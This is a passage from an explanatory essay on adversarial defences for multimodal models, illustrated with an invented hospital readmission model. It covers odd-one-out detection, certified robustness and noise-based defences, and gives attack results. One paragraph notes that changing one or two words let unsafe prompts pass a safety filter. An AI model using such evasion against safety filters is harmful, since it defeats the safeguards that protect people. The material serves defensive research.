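Suppose a hospital applied this defence to the summary, laboratory values and medication list in the invented patient's record. For simplicity, each fusion network outputs one readmission score. An attacker has rewritten the summary, so the score is +1.0 without the summary but −0.7 with all three parts, −0.9 without the laboratory values and −0.8 without the medication list. If the odd-one-out network gives the summary a probability of 0.85, the laboratory values 0.05, the medication list 0.02 and "none" 0.08, the weighted output is +0.73 and the model still predicts readmission. If the network misses the edit and gives "none" 0.88 and the summary 0.05, the output is −0.63.

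The encoders stay fixed during training. At each step, the team computes an attack on each modality in turn against the current defended model, then adjusts the odd-one-out network and the fusion layer so that they identify the altered modality and still predict correctly. On the road scenes, this meant training only about 3.3 per cent of the model's parameters.

The tests allowed ten gradient steps against images and sound, and one replaced word per sentence against text. These are some of the results, with scores in per cent:

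| Task | Altered modality | Altered modality identified | Score with the defence | Score with a random odd-one-out network | Model without that modality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting cars | Colour image | 93.5 | 85.1 | 17.9 | 90.4 |
| Detecting cars | Laser depth map | 98.2 | 87.8 | 1.8 | 93.2 |
| Detecting cars | Stereo depth map | 98.0 | 89.8 | 1.1 | 92.8 |
| Kitchen actions | Picture | 73.4 | 16.8 | 0.0 | 21.9 |
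| Positive or negative review | Text | 86.4 | 66.1 | 63.0 | 69.8 |
| Positive or negative review | Audio | 95.3 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 78.6 |

The defence's scores are close to those in the last column, which is about the best we could expect without making the encoders more robust. Car detection is the clearest success, since an attack on the colour image had reduced the undefended model's score to 14.3.

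On the film reviews, which are more like a readmission model, the odd-one-out network did surprisingly little against altered inputs. Replacing its output with random guesses lowered accuracy by only three points when the text was altered, and raised it slightly when the audio was altered. Most of the improvement over the undefended 39.5 per cent therefore probably came from training the fusion layer on altered examples. The odd-one-out network did help on unaltered reviews, where accuracy was 82.0 per cent with it and 75.4 per cent with random guesses.

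The network identified altered modalities best where the modalities were most redundant. Any one of the three road-scene inputs is enough to detect cars with an average precision of 87 to 93, and all three together reach 93.5. The three inputs therefore carry the same information, so a false version of one stands out. In the kitchen clips, single modalities identify 12 to 19 per cent of actions, and all three together identify 30 per cent. Each modality carries information the others lack, so unaltered sound and motion may not contradict a false picture.

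Low redundancy also caused false alarms. The network wrongly named a modality in 33.2 per cent of unaltered kitchen inputs, compared with 3.8 per cent for road scenes and 5.2 per cent for reviews. These errors do less harm than MATCH's, because the model relies on its other modalities and nobody has to review a record. The defended model's accuracy on unaltered kitchen clips was 31.4 per cent, slightly above the undefended model's 30.2 per cent.

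Comparing predictions instead of features worked less well. When the odd-one-out network received only the outputs of separate single-modality models, it identified altered pictures in 54.7 per cent of cases and altered text in 78.5 per cent. A hospital that compared only two risk scores, one from the note and one from the tables, would probably lose useful detail too.

There are two reasons for caution about these tests. First, the attacks maximised the error of the final prediction, which takes the odd-one-out network into account but doesn't directly aim to make it identify the wrong modality as altered. Tramèr and Carlini's team broke so many defences that a more specialised attack might do better here too. Second, the benefit may depend on training against attacks on every modality. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks to robots and vehicles, reports that training against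 attacks on one channel can make a model more vulnerable on the others. A hospital that trained its model only on altered notes might therefore make it more vulnerable to altered laboratory values. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that attacks succeed more easily on some modalities than others, and proposes a training method that takes these differences into account.

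### Why two modalities aren't enough

Yang and Lin's team limit their method to inputs with at least three modalities, of which the attacker alters one. Three modalities allow three comparisons. If the summary disagrees with both the laboratory values and the medication list, while those two agree, the summary is the odd one out. Two modalities allow only one comparison, and as with MATCH, a disagreement doesn't show which modality is false.

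A network with two inputs could still learn to recognise signs of altered text, such as the misspellings that DeepWordBug leaves. But these are signs of a particular attack rather than of an inconsistency between the inputs, and a fluent false sentence would show few of them.

If a model has only notes and tables, a disagreement between them is a reason to check the record but not to discard either part. But the hospital could split the tables by source, for instance into laboratory analyser results and pharmacy orders, which would give it three sources to compare.

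A defence that uses a third source to settle a conflict between two parts of a record needs that source to be independent. Diagnosis codes aren't independent of the summary, because coders work from it. If a false summary led the coder to leave out N17.9 (acute kidney failure, unspecified), the summary and the codes would agree with each other and conflict with the creatinine series. A defence that follows the majority would then discard the creatinine series, even though it is the accurate evidence.

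### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the model's prediction for a particular input. It holds against adaptive attackers because it covers every change up to that size. In the methods described here, the proof relies on random sampling, so it holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9 per cent.

In *MMCert*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) present what they describe as the first certified defence for multimodal models. They tested it on road scenes and on recognising emotions from video clips, each with 108 image frames and 79,380 audio samples. For each clip, the model makes 100 predictions, each from a new random selection of only 5 image frames and 1,000 audio samples, and the most common answer is used.

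If an attacker has altered only a few elements, many of the random selections contain none of them. Let *q* be the share that contain none. The other selections, a share of 1 − *q*, could at worst all switch from the leading answer *A* to the runner-up *B*. Leaving out small rounding terms, the prediction is safe if

*p_A − p_B ≥ 2(1 − q)*

where *p_A* and *p_B* are cautious estimates of how often the model gives each answer.

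With 8 altered image frames and 8 altered audio samples, *q* is about 0.61, so the lead must be at least 0.78. MMCert guaranteed the correct answer for more than 40 per cent of test clips under these conditions. With 10 of each, the required lead is 0.93, but even a unanimous vote of 100 can establish a lead of only about 0.83 at the required confidence, so the certified accuracy was zero. More votes would extend the guarantee only slightly, because at 12 of each the required lead exceeds 1.

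The same formula gives discouraging results for a discharge summary. If an attacker may change 40 words of a 1,000-word summary, the strictest limit in the MATCH study, the required lead is below 1 only when *q* is above a half, which means that each vote can read at most 16 words. A readmission model will get little information from 16 random words. MMCert can sample more heavily from the modality that the attacker is less able to alter, such as the laboratory values, but the model then relies mostly on that modality.

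Certifying robustness to one or two changed words is easier, but it isn't clearly desirable. Adding "no" before "acute kidney injury" is a one-word change, and a good model should react to it. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* when certifying a filter for unsafe combinations of images and text. Changing one or two words or word fragments was often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe, and their method could certify robustness to an average of only 0.33 such changes.

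Their main contribution is a single certificate that covers simultaneous changes to numbers and to words or categories. Separate certificates can't be combined, because each is valid only if the attacker leaves the other modality unchanged. In the earlier late-fusion example, the total score was 0.8 × text + 0.4 × tables = 2.0. The prediction stays the same if the text score alone drops by less than 2.5, or if the tables' score alone drops by less than 5. A drop of 1.5 in the text score and 3 in the tables' score lowers the total by 2.4 and flips the prediction, although each drop is within its own limit.

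Delattre and colleagues also tested their method on census records with numerical and categorical fields, which resemble a hospital table more closely than images do. They rescaled the numerical fields and measured the combined change to them as one distance. The method certified over 30 per cent of the records at a distance of 1.9 when the attacker could change only numbers, but none beyond 0.75 when the attacker could also change two categories.

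The guarantees require a lot of computing. Certifying one image with text took about 500 seconds on an H100, a powerful graphics processor, because the model has to process 10,000 noisy copies. At that rate, a hospital with 100 discharges a day would need about 14 hours of computing. A faster version took 44 seconds but gave weaker guarantees. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that certification usually requires tens to hundreds of thousands of copies per input, and studies how the guarantee shrinks with fewer. The noise can also lower accuracy on unaltered inputs.

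Neither MMCert nor the combined certificate was published with a test on patient records. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) mentions certification of prompts for medical vision-language models, but describes a guarantee for a whole system that fuses modalities and generates text as still difficult to achieve.

### Robust-MAIL and random noise

*Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat, 2026) presents Robust-MAIL, a defence for models that analyse medical images. It replaces some of the network's learned image filters with random ones, adds noise to the weights that determine which features matter, and trains the model on attacked images. The model draws new random values for each prediction, so an attack computed against one draw may not work on the next.

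On photographs of skin lesions, a standard ten-step attack reduced the accuracy of the version without these defences to zero. Robust-MAIL kept an accuracy of 65.6 per cent, compared with 60.8 per cent for the best earlier defence tested. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, Robust-MAIL kept 90.5 per cent, compared with 86.2 per cent for the best earlier defence.

The tests were only partly adaptive. The attacker knew the model and could calculate gradients through it, but the researchers redrew the noise between the attack and the evaluation. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep fresh random draws secret, provided the attacker knows how they are generated. Such an attacker can look for a change that works on average over many draws, but Dhar and colleagues report no attack of this kind. They ran AutoAttack and another strong attack only from a substitute model, and Robust-MAIL's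 accuracy on skin lesions was higher against these, at 78.6 and 80.7 per cent. The printed step size, 10/255 per pixel, is also larger than the total change allowed, 4/255, which makes the main attacks rather coarse.

It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement is real. Carlini and colleagues warn about gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the harmful inputs. Random noise can have that effect, and a better attack still finds the inputs.

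Robust-MAIL also provides no evidence about consistency. Each of the six datasets in its attack tests contains one kind of image, such as skin photographs or mammograms. The model's branches share what they learn across different diseases, but the tests include no second source of information about the same patient that could contradict an altered image.

### Attackers who change several parts

An attacker who can alter two modalities can make them support each other. Delattre and colleagues cite earlier work on image-and-text models in which changing only the image or only the text often failed, while coordinated changes to both succeeded much more often. The odd-one-out defence does not address such attacks, because its training never alters more than one modality at a time, and Yang and Lin's team leave attacks on several modalities to future work.

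If the invented patient's doctor wrote the same false account into her summary, codes and medication list, only the creatinine values would contradict it. A detector that gave every disagreement equal weight might well flag the creatinine values as wrong.

The only figure for coordinated changes to notes and codes comes from the primary-care simulation in *Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop*. It models administrative AI as a chain of five steps, including documentation and coding, and runs each scenario 100 times. Attacking documentation and coding together caused 1.55 times as much error as attacking a single step when distortion size and feedback were the same.

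This greater damage does not necessarily mean that the two attacks reinforce each other. If the stated distortion applied at each step, the attacker made twice as many changes but caused only about one and a half times the error. The coordinated attacks also stayed below the study's threshold for clinically relevant amplification, which only the slow, persistent attack crossed.

A simulation can show what follows from its assumptions, such as how errors in notes and codes add up if each step passes on a given share of them. It can also show which assumptions matter most, and so what a hospital should measure. It can't show that a real hospital's software passes on errors at the assumed rate. The 1.55 figure measures error in an administrative chain, not how often coordinated edits would flip a multimodal model's prediction or get past a detector that compares notes with tables.
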